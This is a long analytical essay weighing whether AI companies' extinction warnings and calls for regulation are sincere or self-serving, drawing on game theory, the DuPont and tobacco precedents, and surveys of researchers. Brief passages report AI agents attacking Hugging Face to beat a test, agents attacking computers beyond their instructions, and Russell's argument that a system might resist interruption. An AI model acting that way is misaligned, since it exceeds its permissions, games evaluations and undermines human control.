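On a podcast in May 2025, quoted by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accepted that job losses and loss of control were legitimate worries but said he thought Anthropic was inflating them to serve an agenda. In October he described that agenda as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and said the company was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups, as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). By August 2026 he was objecting to the federal regulator that Amodei and Hassabis favoured. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American vehicle-licensing offices known for their queues, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China went ahead. But a queue would also delay Anthropic's models, so this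 objection is stronger as a warning about national competitiveness than as evidence of what Anthropic stood to gain.

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team who once taught Altman, is more concerned for open-source developers. In a 2023 interview with the *Australian Financial Review*, reported by Business Insider, he claimed that the largest technology companies hoped to provoke strict regulation with the "bad idea that AI could make us go extinct." *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) compares these companies to oil companies that spread fear of nuclear power. The comparison fits warnings about open-weight models better than it fits the extinction statement, because the oil companies were warning about someone else's product.

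In an October 2023 post reproduced by DailyAI, Yann LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of "attempting to perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry." He feared that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies in California and China would control what everyone reads and sees. In 2025, Anthropic described a cyberattack that it claimed AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and a US senator responded by calling for tougher rules. According to The Decoder, LeCun then accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to get open models regulated out of the market.

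Anthropic has answered the general charge by pointing to exemptions for smaller developers in laws it supported. This is a good reply to Sacks's complaint about start-ups but a poor one to Ng and LeCun, because a company that publishes open weights can be as large as Meta. Townhall's opinion piece names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process and notes that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit in a year. A company that rich could easily afford an audit, so only rules that treated open models differently could hurt it.

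Regulatory capture is also a poor explanation of which companies warn. Under this theory, the firms with the most money for lawyers and compliance staff should want regulation most, yet the heads of Meta and Nvidia have tended to play down the danger. Meta gains from open models and Nvidia from selling chips to everyone, which could account for their positions, but that explanation relies on each company's business model rather than its size.

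The critics also have interests. LeCun worked for Meta when he accused its competitors in 2023, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. Martin Casado, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, discussed regulatory capture by large technology companies in a statement to the US Senate. In the same statement, he claimed that the industry had "solved" the problem of explaining how AI models reach their conclusions, which few researchers in the field would have accepted. Some defenders have interests too. Fortune (2025) quotes the investor Reid Hoffman calling Anthropic "one of the good guys" and notes that his firm had invested in it. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, called the idea that safety talk is merely commercial a "convenient line" for people who want AI to advance as fast as possible.

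Ng advises against guessing at motives and prefers to argue about what a policy would do. His later writing shows why. In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) accepted that Anthropic's Mythos model, which is good at finding flaws in software, had created a legitimate security risk, but warned that lobbyists would exploit that risk. He compared this to the licensing of hair braiders. Poor hygiene can spread lice, but many US states require hundreds of hours of training for a licence, which mostly keeps small businesses out. Lobbyists can use a real danger to justify a bad rule, so proving that the danger is real doesn't refute the charge of regulatory capture.

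### Danger as proof of power

Ng argued in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* that danger can advertise a technology, because if it could destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot!" He added that fear is an easy way to get attention and lets a company present its own product as the safe alternative to its competitors' dangerous ones.

The timing of the 2026 warnings gives some support to a commercial motive. Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially for stock-market listings that summer, at valuations of $1 trillion or more. Experts and former officials quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, thought the companies were seeking public favour and a say over their own safety rules just as they needed new capital. But both companies had already been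 issuing warnings for years. A better test would compare how often they warned just before raising money with how often they warned at other times.

It is also unclear whether warning about a product's dangers helps to sell it. Investors may like hearing that a model is powerful, but a business customer who reads that AI agents attacked computers they had not been asked to attack has a reason not to buy. Sacks made this point himself when he argued that the market already punishes models that behave in unpredictable or unauthorised ways. If he is right, a company that wanted to advertise would stress its models' abilities without mentioning their misbehaviour.

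A reputation for caution is a more plausible commercial asset than a reputation for danger, and Amodei has described how Anthropic uses it. In a passage quoted by thezvi, he recalls that many recruits joined because of some responsible practice at Anthropic. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in that practice. Amodei presents this as a way to improve the whole industry. Appearing careful also helps Anthropic recruit better staff, so the company benefits when people believe that care is necessary. That gives it a reason to warn about AI in general, even if no customer chooses Claude for seeming dangerous.

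The desire for publicity explains a company's general warnings about AI much better than it explains detailed proposals for regulation. A company that wanted only publicity could sign the extinction statement and give interviews. Asking for a law that lets the government block its releases adds a risk and attracts little extra attention.

### Future dangers and present harms

Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI executives distract from discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information by talking about enormous future dangers, which make these problems look small. Such talk, he argues, also lets them claim that only they can control what they have built. He contrasts them with cigarette makers, whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 to plan their response to evidence that smoking was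 harmful and decided to ask for more research.

Kayser-Bril, of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, supports this with a sequence of events. A 2016 US government document and a 2021 European Commission document did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and then praised voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. He also finds it suspicious that none of the executives who signed the pause letter paused. Elon Musk is the clearest example, since he founded xAI the same year.

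The sequence fits his account but doesn't establish it. The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 also came between the earlier documents and von der Leyen's speech, and could have changed what officials worried about even without a letter. The pause letter itself warned about propaganda and job losses, and the heads of the leading companies had refused to sign it. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 still covered discrimination and deepfakes. Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that the executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired.

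Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint about the warnings of 2026. She told the Associated Press that discussion of existential risk was again displacing discussion of present dangers, such as military systems that already help to kill people. The report also lists data centres' effect on the environment, mass surveillance and hacking by AI systems among the subjects that companies would rather avoid. Amodei, at least, has discussed hacking openly. His September essay gave the Hugging Face attack as one of its two reasons for slowing down. As the feared dangers have come closer, warnings about them have become less useful for diverting attention from present harms.

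Warnings about extinction can distract people from AI bias only if attention is so limited that worry about one displaces worry about the other. Researchers have tested this in experiments. If hearing about one danger makes people more concerned about the other, a company that tried to distract them this way would increase their concern about bias.

### Safety work as a substitute for law

Sacks thinks AI companies use safety to get more regulation, but Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use it to get less. They draw on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished two ways of using technology to reduce the burden of the law. *Avoidance* puts an activity beyond the reach of an existing rule or makes breaches harder to detect. *Change* influences the rules that legislators make next.

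Training a model on synthetic data, meaning data generated by another program, is an example of avoidance. Companies promote it as a way to protect privacy and reduce bias. But it also lets lawyers argue that privacy law doesn't apply, because nobody "collected" the data and it identifies no one.

Companies treat evaluations, the tests that measure what a model can do, as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, in which a given test result triggers a given safeguard. But they also call the science of evaluation too immature for detailed legislation. Amodei used this argument in 2024 when he warned against legislating "too prescriptively, too early". Further research then makes the voluntary system look more scientific, which gives legislators another reason to wait. Yew and Judge compare the independent evaluators in such a system to the agencies that rated bonds for the banks that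 paid them. The comparison became stronger in 2026, when Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

The two researchers analysed public documents and did not try to prove intent. They also accept that the techniques may work as advertised. Their argument nevertheless shows that a company can oppose strict law and still seek regulatory capture, a possibility the usual debate overlooks. A company might oppose a demanding rule and later support a mild one that requires what it already does. It would then pay almost nothing to comply, while a competitor with different methods would have to change them. One could detect this by comparing each rule a company supports with its practices at the time.

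### Asking for a rule while racing

An AI company may also want regulation because competition forces it to do something it would rather not do. Suppose companies A and B each decide whether to race or slow down. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gets one point more by racing than by slowing down, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 2, though each would get 3 if both slowed down. This is a prisoner's dilemma. If a law took 2 points from any company that raced, racing would earn 2 instead of 4 against a rival that slowed down, and 0 instead of 2 against a rival that raced. Each company would then do better by slowing down, whatever the other did, so both would slow down and get 3.

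In this situation a sincere company would ask for a binding law and keep racing until it got one. This would look hypocritical, but slowing down alone would leave it with 1 point. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) reports a related result from a model of two kinds of company, those that build a general-purpose system and those that adapt it for a particular use. Suitable safety standards for both can act as a commitment and make the technology safer and better-performing than it would be without regulation. Weak standards that apply only to the adapting company can make it less safe. It therefore matters whether a developer asks for rules on its own work or only on its customers' work.

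The payoff of 3 for slowing down together could come from a lower chance of catastrophe, which would also benefit the public. It could also come from both companies spending less on training while charging the same for subscriptions, at their customers' expense. Two companies that wanted to form a cartel would therefore ask for the same law as two that feared a catastrophe.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini made the second accusation in a California court on 18 September 2026. The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow development. They said this happened chiefly on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported Amodei's essay within hours, and they also cited the pacing petition. They objected to rivals agreeing to slow down and giving paying customers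 less for their money, but not to a company slowing down by itself.

AI companies that agree to slow development together run a serious risk of violating the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such coordination as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing exemptions for joint research protect it only in part. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, told Clubic that the companies had made matters worse by talking about slowing down rather than about developing safety procedures together, with slower releases as a consequence. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, argued instead that an agreement to prevent a catastrophe increases output in the end, and that the law allows restrictions that serve a legitimate joint purpose.

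In a post of 13 September, quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to stop asking for a law. He wrote that they had a duopoly on the most capable AI and could slow down whenever they liked. He thought slowing down would even be in their financial interest, because a damaging cyberattack could expose them to huge lawsuits and customers want reliable models. If so, the companies were never in a prisoner's dilemma and don't need a law to escape one. But Sacks also told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it." Five days later, the subscribers sued over an agreement of that kind. His advice therefore works only if each company is willing to slow down without knowing what the other will do.

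The New Indian Express column describes a model of a two-player race, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which the harm from losing control can outweigh the benefit of winning, so a company that is frightened enough might be willing to pause. In the model, both players may pause, both may race, the leader may pause while the laggard tries to catch up, or both may want to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In the last case the players need reassurance more than penalties, and Amodei's embedded evaluators could provide it inside American companies but not between countries. The columnist points out that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering everyday questions.

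Having evaluators check compliance with a limit doesn't show whether the companies are forming a cartel, because a cartel also needs to catch members who cheat. The terms of the agreement are more revealing. Frightened companies would want the limit to lapse once independent tests showed that their safeguards worked, whereas a cartel would want it to last. Frightened companies would also leave each other free to be safer than the common standard. Carmakers did the opposite when they worked together on technology to reduce emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars, according to Clubic.

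### Where the explanations part ways

| Motive | Rule the company would seek | What it would say about danger | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back rivals | One that it already meets and they don't | Open or less established models are the problem | Support for a rule that costs it more than its rivals |
| Advertising | None, or one that never takes effect | AI is immensely powerful | Detailed disclosure of its own failures |
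| Distraction | One that covers only distant dangers | The worst harm lies in the future | Support for strict rules on present harms |
| Leaving a dangerous race | One that binds all close competitors | Speed makes the danger worse | Opposition to such a rule when it is about to pass |
| Forming a cartel | A lasting limit that the companies run themselves | Competition is the problem | A limit that ends when outsiders confirm the safeguards |

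In September 2026, an opinion writer at Townhall argued that Amodei's silence about product liability revealed a commercial motive, because audits are cheap for a large company and liability isn't. In November, Amodei proposed that companies remain liable even if they complied with the new law, which counts against that version of the charge. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to build the next, and whom this would favor depends on which models it covers. If it applied only to models more capable than any before them, it would mainly burden the leader, which in late 2026 could well be Anthropic. If it applied to every developer's next model, it would also slow the companies trying to catch up and help keep the leader in front.

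### DuPont and the ozone treaty

Two large American companies faced the same suspicion after supporting strict rules on their own products. DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, and produced about a quarter of the global supply. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, then spent more than a decade arguing that the evidence was insufficient. In September 1986, a year after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, it publicly supported international limits. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production by the end of the century. In March 1988 DuPont first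 refused to end production, but within three weeks, after a major scientific review, it announced that it would stop.

DuPont had a good deal to gain from restrictions on CFCs. They were old products with thin profits and made up only about 2% of its sales, while the substitutes cost several times as much and only a few large chemical companies could develop them. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe argued in 1997 that this commercial advantage largely explained the company's strategy. In his 2003 history of the ozone negotiations, Edward Parson found little support for the popular story that DuPont had substitutes ready when it changed sides. As in the race game, DuPont also had reason to want rules that bound its competitors too. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978 while much of Europe had not, and an international treaty would protect American producers from facing strict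 rules alone again.

The public benefited enormously, whatever DuPont's reasons were. Governments later strengthened the treaty to require a full phase-out, and a 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would return to its 1980 state by about 2040. The main drawback was that many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed in 2016 to reduce. DuPont could profit from a ban, as capture theory suggests, but that would have been a poor reason to oppose it.

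### Philip Morris and the 2009 tobacco law

Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro and had about half the American cigarette market, fought the Food and Drug Administration's attempt to regulate cigarettes in the 1990s. After the industry won in the Supreme Court in 2000, the company began to support a law giving the agency that power, and Congress passed one in 2009. Philip Morris's competitors Reynolds American and Lorillard opposed the law and called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

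Critics had reason to say that the 2009 US tobacco law favoured Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro. Restrictions on advertising make it harder for smokers to hear about alternatives to the leading brand, and the law required official permission for new products while letting most existing ones stay on sale. It also prevented the Food and Drug Administration from banning cigarettes altogether. But Philip Morris wasn't the only company to benefit. The law exempted menthol from its ban on flavoured cigarettes, and this was worth most to Lorillard, the maker of Newport. Philip Morris's share of the market was still about half ten years later, so the law may have protected its position but didn't give it a monopoly.

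Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied Philip Morris's internal documents in 2005 and found another motive for wanting regulation. Executives hoped it would make the company look legitimate and responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. An AI company could want regulation for the same reasons, and an observer who looked only for damage to rivals would miss them.

The benefit to the public is real but difficult to measure. The law banned misleading labels such as "light" and restricted marketing to young people, but courts blocked the graphic health warnings it required. The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to under 12% in 2021, but it had been falling for decades, federal cigarette tax had risen sharply in 2009, and many smokers had switched to e-cigarettes. The law gave the public health groups that backed it an agency with real powers, and it guaranteed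 Philip Morris that the agency couldn't abolish the company's main product.

Unlike an AI company that raises the alarm itself, DuPont and Philip Morris denied or disputed for years that their products were dangerous, and accepted regulation only after outside scientists had established the danger. Legislators could therefore judge the danger without relying on the company that might profit from the rule. With the newest AI models, they often can't.

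## What signatories and other experts say about their reasons

Most of the evidence about why people sign these statements comes from asking them, because few internal documents from AI companies are public. In the case of tobacco, researchers learned from Philip Morris's internal documents why the company wanted regulation.

### Why people signed the pause letter

For the most detailed study of signatories' reasons, *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Struckman and Kupiec emailed 143 early signatories of the pause letter. These were the first hundred with public addresses and nearly every early signatory from MIT. They received 37 contributions, a response rate of 26%, and interviewed 21 people.

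The interviews covered the letter, how far people agreed with it and what they hoped would happen to AI. Anyone too busy to talk could fill in one of two forms. The students used the longer one to ask what had made people sign, what outcome they had wanted and what should happen next. Both forms included statements to rate from 1 to 5, such as "I believe that an AI Moratorium is necessary" and "I believe that an AI Moratorium will happen".

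Almost none of the respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority didn't share the letter's apocalyptic scenario. Alessandro Perilli, a technology executive, doubted that any signatory had expected a pause. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory hadn't read the whole letter.

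The signatories all thought AI development was moving too fast, and they signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies some justification for being cautious. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, did not expect a thousand signatures to achieve anything, but he did expect a good deal from regulators. The signatories worried mostly about immediate problems: false information, people's attachment to chatbots, fraud, lost jobs, low pay for workers who label training data, and the power of a few companies. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

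These answers show that many people signed the pause letter because of present harms, which counts against the idea that it was a distraction from them. The letter is also weaker evidence of extinction risk, because people worried about job losses would have signed it even if they saw no such risk.

The students acknowledged their "exceptionally small sample size and unabashed sampling bias", and their paper was not peer-reviewed. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May 2023, when the letter had attracted enormous attention but no company had paused. By then, signatories who had hoped for a pause might have found it more comfortable to remember signing for the publicity. People may also hide a financial motive or fail to notice it in themselves. Most of the people the students quoted were academics, so their answers are weak evidence of why a chief executive signs.

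### Comments on the pacing petition

Some company staff who signed the pacing petition in July 2026 added comments, mainly about speed and competition. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" that no company would leave on its own, Business Standard reported. Ethan Perez of Anthropic wrote that safety teams already had to sprint to prevent new risks every few months and would eventually hit problems that needed more time. Stephanie Chan of Google had worked in AI for a decade and was still surprised by how fast it advanced.

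Changes in the technology probably explain part of the contrast with 2023, but the two texts also attracted different people. The petition is about automated AI research, and its signatories work at the companies that do it. They also commented under their own names, where their managers could read what they said, while Struckman and Kupiec let people speak anonymously.

The comments that fit least well with an employer's interests are therefore the most useful. Shengjia Zhao of Meta, whose chief executive publicly disagreed, warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks" if the trend continued unmanaged, according to Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data*. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government got involved. Some signatories shared the critics' worry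 about regulatory capture, cautioning against a system that favoured a handful of large companies over smaller competitors. Some of them work for companies that might benefit from such a system.

### Whether experts outside the companies agree

The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) thinks the commercial explanations for the warnings are "clearly false". In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, he argues that experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned, and that the executives gave the same warnings before they had AI companies. He adds that such plots would be "incredibly dumb", but that only addresses whether spreading fear is profitable, not what anyone believes.

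Alexander relies on a survey by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, for the views of outside experts. The respondents in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* had all published at leading AI venues, and Alexander describes them as mostly academics. Grace's team surveyed them in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The team asked how likely advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Among the 1,489 people who answered, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18%, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Alexander also notes that 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority.

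The question's wording sets no time limit and includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control. An answer of 10% is therefore a much weaker claim than Evan Hubinger's. Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade was above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

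In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median answer to the same question was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median later doubled, while the mean hardly changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small change in opinion can move the median from one round number to the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the paper on the 2023 survey, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the question was framed.

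Only about a tenth of the researchers contacted in 2024 responded. If half of those who responded put the risk at 10% or more, and worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond, the true share would be a third. If they were three times as likely, it would be a quarter. Even strong self-selection would still leave a large minority worried. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace argues that critics underestimate the survey's methods, partly because her team once described them too briefly. The survey's title also gives worried people no special reason to take part, since it mentions only "progress in AI". Selection can be far worse when people take part because of the subject. At a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees gave an average estimate of 50.5% on a similar question before the discussion began.

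AI researchers look much less alarmed when asked to name their single biggest worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey in the summer of 2024, and analysed 4,260 responses (4.3%). When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and left to answer in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer at 11%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Of the respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

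O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as forecasters and pressing them for probabilities of catastrophe. But the two results are compatible, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The extinction statement makes a claim about priorities as well as danger, and answers to an open question are at least as relevant to the claim about priorities as a probability is. The academics seem to agree with the executives that the risk is real more than they agree with them about how much emphasis it deserves.

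Neither survey quite establishes that outsiders are "just as concerned", because Alexander doesn't compare how academics and company staff answered the same question. His evidence does refute the cruder claim that only people with something to sell take extinction seriously.

More recent surveys suggest the same but measure different things. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks in late 2025 and judged that 18 each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if things continued as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophe were over a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could cause losses that large without threatening anyone's life. In October 2026, Cybernews polled 103 researchers, and nearly 40% wanted to slow development of the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's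 *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, but that sample is too small to be strong evidence.

Alexander also points to individuals such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who now campaign about the danger, though their fellow Turing Award winner Yann LeCun isn't worried. Alexander calls Hinton unaffiliated, which has been true only since 2023, when Hinton left Google after a decade there. Others risked or gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later dropped the condition, but he couldn't have counted on that. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, probably giving up millions.

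Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said his former colleagues' fear was "not a marketing stunt". He accused their executives of softening their language in public while expressing fear in private, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026). If he is right, the executives have been understating their fears, which is hard to reconcile with using them as advertising. But this is one man's account of private conversations, and he wanted the public to be alarmed.

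### What the executives said before they had companies

Four of the five best-known executives warned about advanced AI before they founded or ran a company that built it, so those early warnings aren't open to the usual suspicion of a commercial motive.

| Executive | Early statement | Position at the time | First AI company he co-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | Doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, 2008 | Doctoral student | DeepMind, 2010 |
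| Dario Amodei | Discussion of AI risk strategy, October 2013 | Scientist outside the technology industry | Anthropic, 2021 |
| Elon Musk | Tweet calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", August 2014 | Head of Tesla and SpaceX, investor in AI start-ups | OpenAI, 2015 |
| Sam Altman | Blog post, "Machine intelligence, part 1", February 2015 | President of the start-up investor Y Combinator | OpenAI, 2015 |
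| Demis Hassabis | Signature on the research-priorities letter, January 2015 | Head of DeepMind | DeepMind, 2010 |

Legg wrote in his thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. In a 2011 interview on the website LessWrong, he called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered pathogen. By then he had co-founded DeepMind, but it had no product and was little known. The case is weakest for his co-founder Hassabis. DeepMind's founders asked for an ethics board when Google bought the company in 2014, and Hassabis signed the letter a year later, but he was already running an AI company both times.

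Amodei's earlier views are better documented. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, published a 62-page transcript of the 2013 discussion of its strategy between Amodei, Yudkowsky and others. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he hoped the growing number of organisations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety. Alexander also quotes a *New Yorker* account of how Page Hedley, an ethics adviser whom Amodei had hired, suggested that year that OpenAI might build a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Amodei's proposal of September 2026 is recognisably the same idea as Hedley's. Brockman, whose name appears on OpenAI's November text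 about limits on superintelligence, has no comparable record.

In a 2015 post, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity." In a second post a few days later, he asked governments to regulate its development and suggested requiring human intervention each time a program improved itself. He thanked Amodei in particular for reading drafts, so the two men's early warnings aren't independent evidence of the danger.

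Altman's warning wasn't entirely free of self-interest either. In May 2015 he wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." He proposed a kind of Manhattan Project for AI, and the two men announced OpenAI that December. Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI made the email public.

Alexander goes too far in calling the old and new warnings "the exact same". Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, mentions the need to solve safety problems but mostly promises abundance. OpenAI was raising tens of billions of dollars that year, so the fact that its chief executive talked less about danger is some evidence against the idea that AI companies use fear to attract investors.

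### Sincere people with something to gain

David Krueger, who suggested the format of the extinction statement, told Canadian MPs that the idea of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because the concerns went back decades. But he said chief executives might sometimes exaggerate to promote their products, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He thought they feared what they were building and wanted something to defuse the race, but generally didn't believe anything could. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, gave a less flattering mix of reasons in Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America*: fundraising, self-justification, engaging an audience and a little ego.

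Altman's email shows how fear of AI can lead someone to start an AI company. If someone thinks that AI is dangerous, that others will build it anyway and that he would be more careful than they would, he has a reason to start a laboratory. The founders' old statements are good evidence that they thought AI was dangerous, but much poorer evidence for their belief that the world is safer if their own company is in the lead. Because that second belief makes them rich, self-interest is more likely to have distorted it, even if they were sincere about the danger.

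This is also why Alexander's argument doesn't settle the question of regulatory capture. A founder who honestly believes his competitors are reckless will want rules that restrain them, and he may never notice that the rules also suit his business.

Palisade Research recorded 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania described the series. It found the interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are overrepresented among them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high, and said he would leave if he didn't think his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put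 the chance of extinction at about half. He told Reuters that the companies could stop on their own and that they exaggerate how far they face a pure coordination problem.

Owning shares could make staff more or less inclined to warn about AI, since a warning may raise their company's value or slow its releases. Safety researchers have a more obvious professional interest, because their work matters more if the danger is greater. Hubinger may know the subject better than almost anyone, but his estimate still deserves caution, both because of this interest and because worry about AI probably led him to the field.

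### Why others decline or disagree

Mark Zuckerberg's record is also consistent. In July 2017, when a viewer of a live broadcast asked about Musk's warnings, he called people who promote doomsday scenarios "pretty irresponsible". That was years before Meta released a language model that could compete with OpenAI's, so he didn't invent his optimism to protect such a model. But his company already used AI to rank posts and select advertisements. By Alexander's test, Amodei's and Legg's early warnings are therefore better evidence of disinterested belief than Zuckerberg's optimism.

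In a 2019 article for *Scientific American*, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They said evolution gave social animals that desire, and an AI system wouldn't have it unless people built it in. Critics usually reply, as Stuart Russell has to LeCun directly, that a machine can be dangerous without such a desire. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without interruption, so a capable system might resist people in order to finish its task. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 fit Russell's description better than LeCun's, since their main aim was to beat a test, though the attack was very far from a threat to humanity.

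LeCun worked for Facebook when he wrote the article. He now runs his own AI company, which Alexander says is worth $3 billion. Its investors would be unlikely to welcome a halt to AI development. Neither LeCun's interest nor Amodei's shares refute their arguments.

Some sceptics, like some of those who issue warnings, have little to gain. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors, who had written an influential paper on the risks of language models, rejected the pause letter in 2023 because they thought it ignored harm that companies were already doing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of extinction, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Eric Xing, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University with a doctorate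 in microbiology, doubts that an AI system could easily turn a design for a deadly virus into a real one. He argues that each physical step has to go right, and that if making biology work were simple, designing drugs would be too.

People at the same company also disagree. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, signed the extinction statement in May 2023. Two weeks later *Wired* published an interview in which Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he wasn't at all worried about human-level AI arriving. Zhao and Zuckerberg also disagreed about the pacing petition. In both cases the scientists and engineers were more alarmed than the chief executive, although both sides had a stake in their company's success.

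## What the companies did after signing

An executive who asks for regulation in general eventually has to take a position on a particular bill. Anyone can compare these positions, along with donations and release dates, with the warnings. The public record includes companies' letters to governors but little of their private lobbying, and nearly everything known about pauses in training comes from the companies that paused.

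### Positions on particular laws

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper on the draft AI Act. *Time* magazine published the paper in June 2023. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, its main model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It objected to wording that might have placed every general-purpose model in the law's high-risk category. Without that wording, the strict duties for high-risk systems would have fallen on companies that adapted a model for a risky purpose, not on OpenAI. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not classify all general-purpose models as high-risk.

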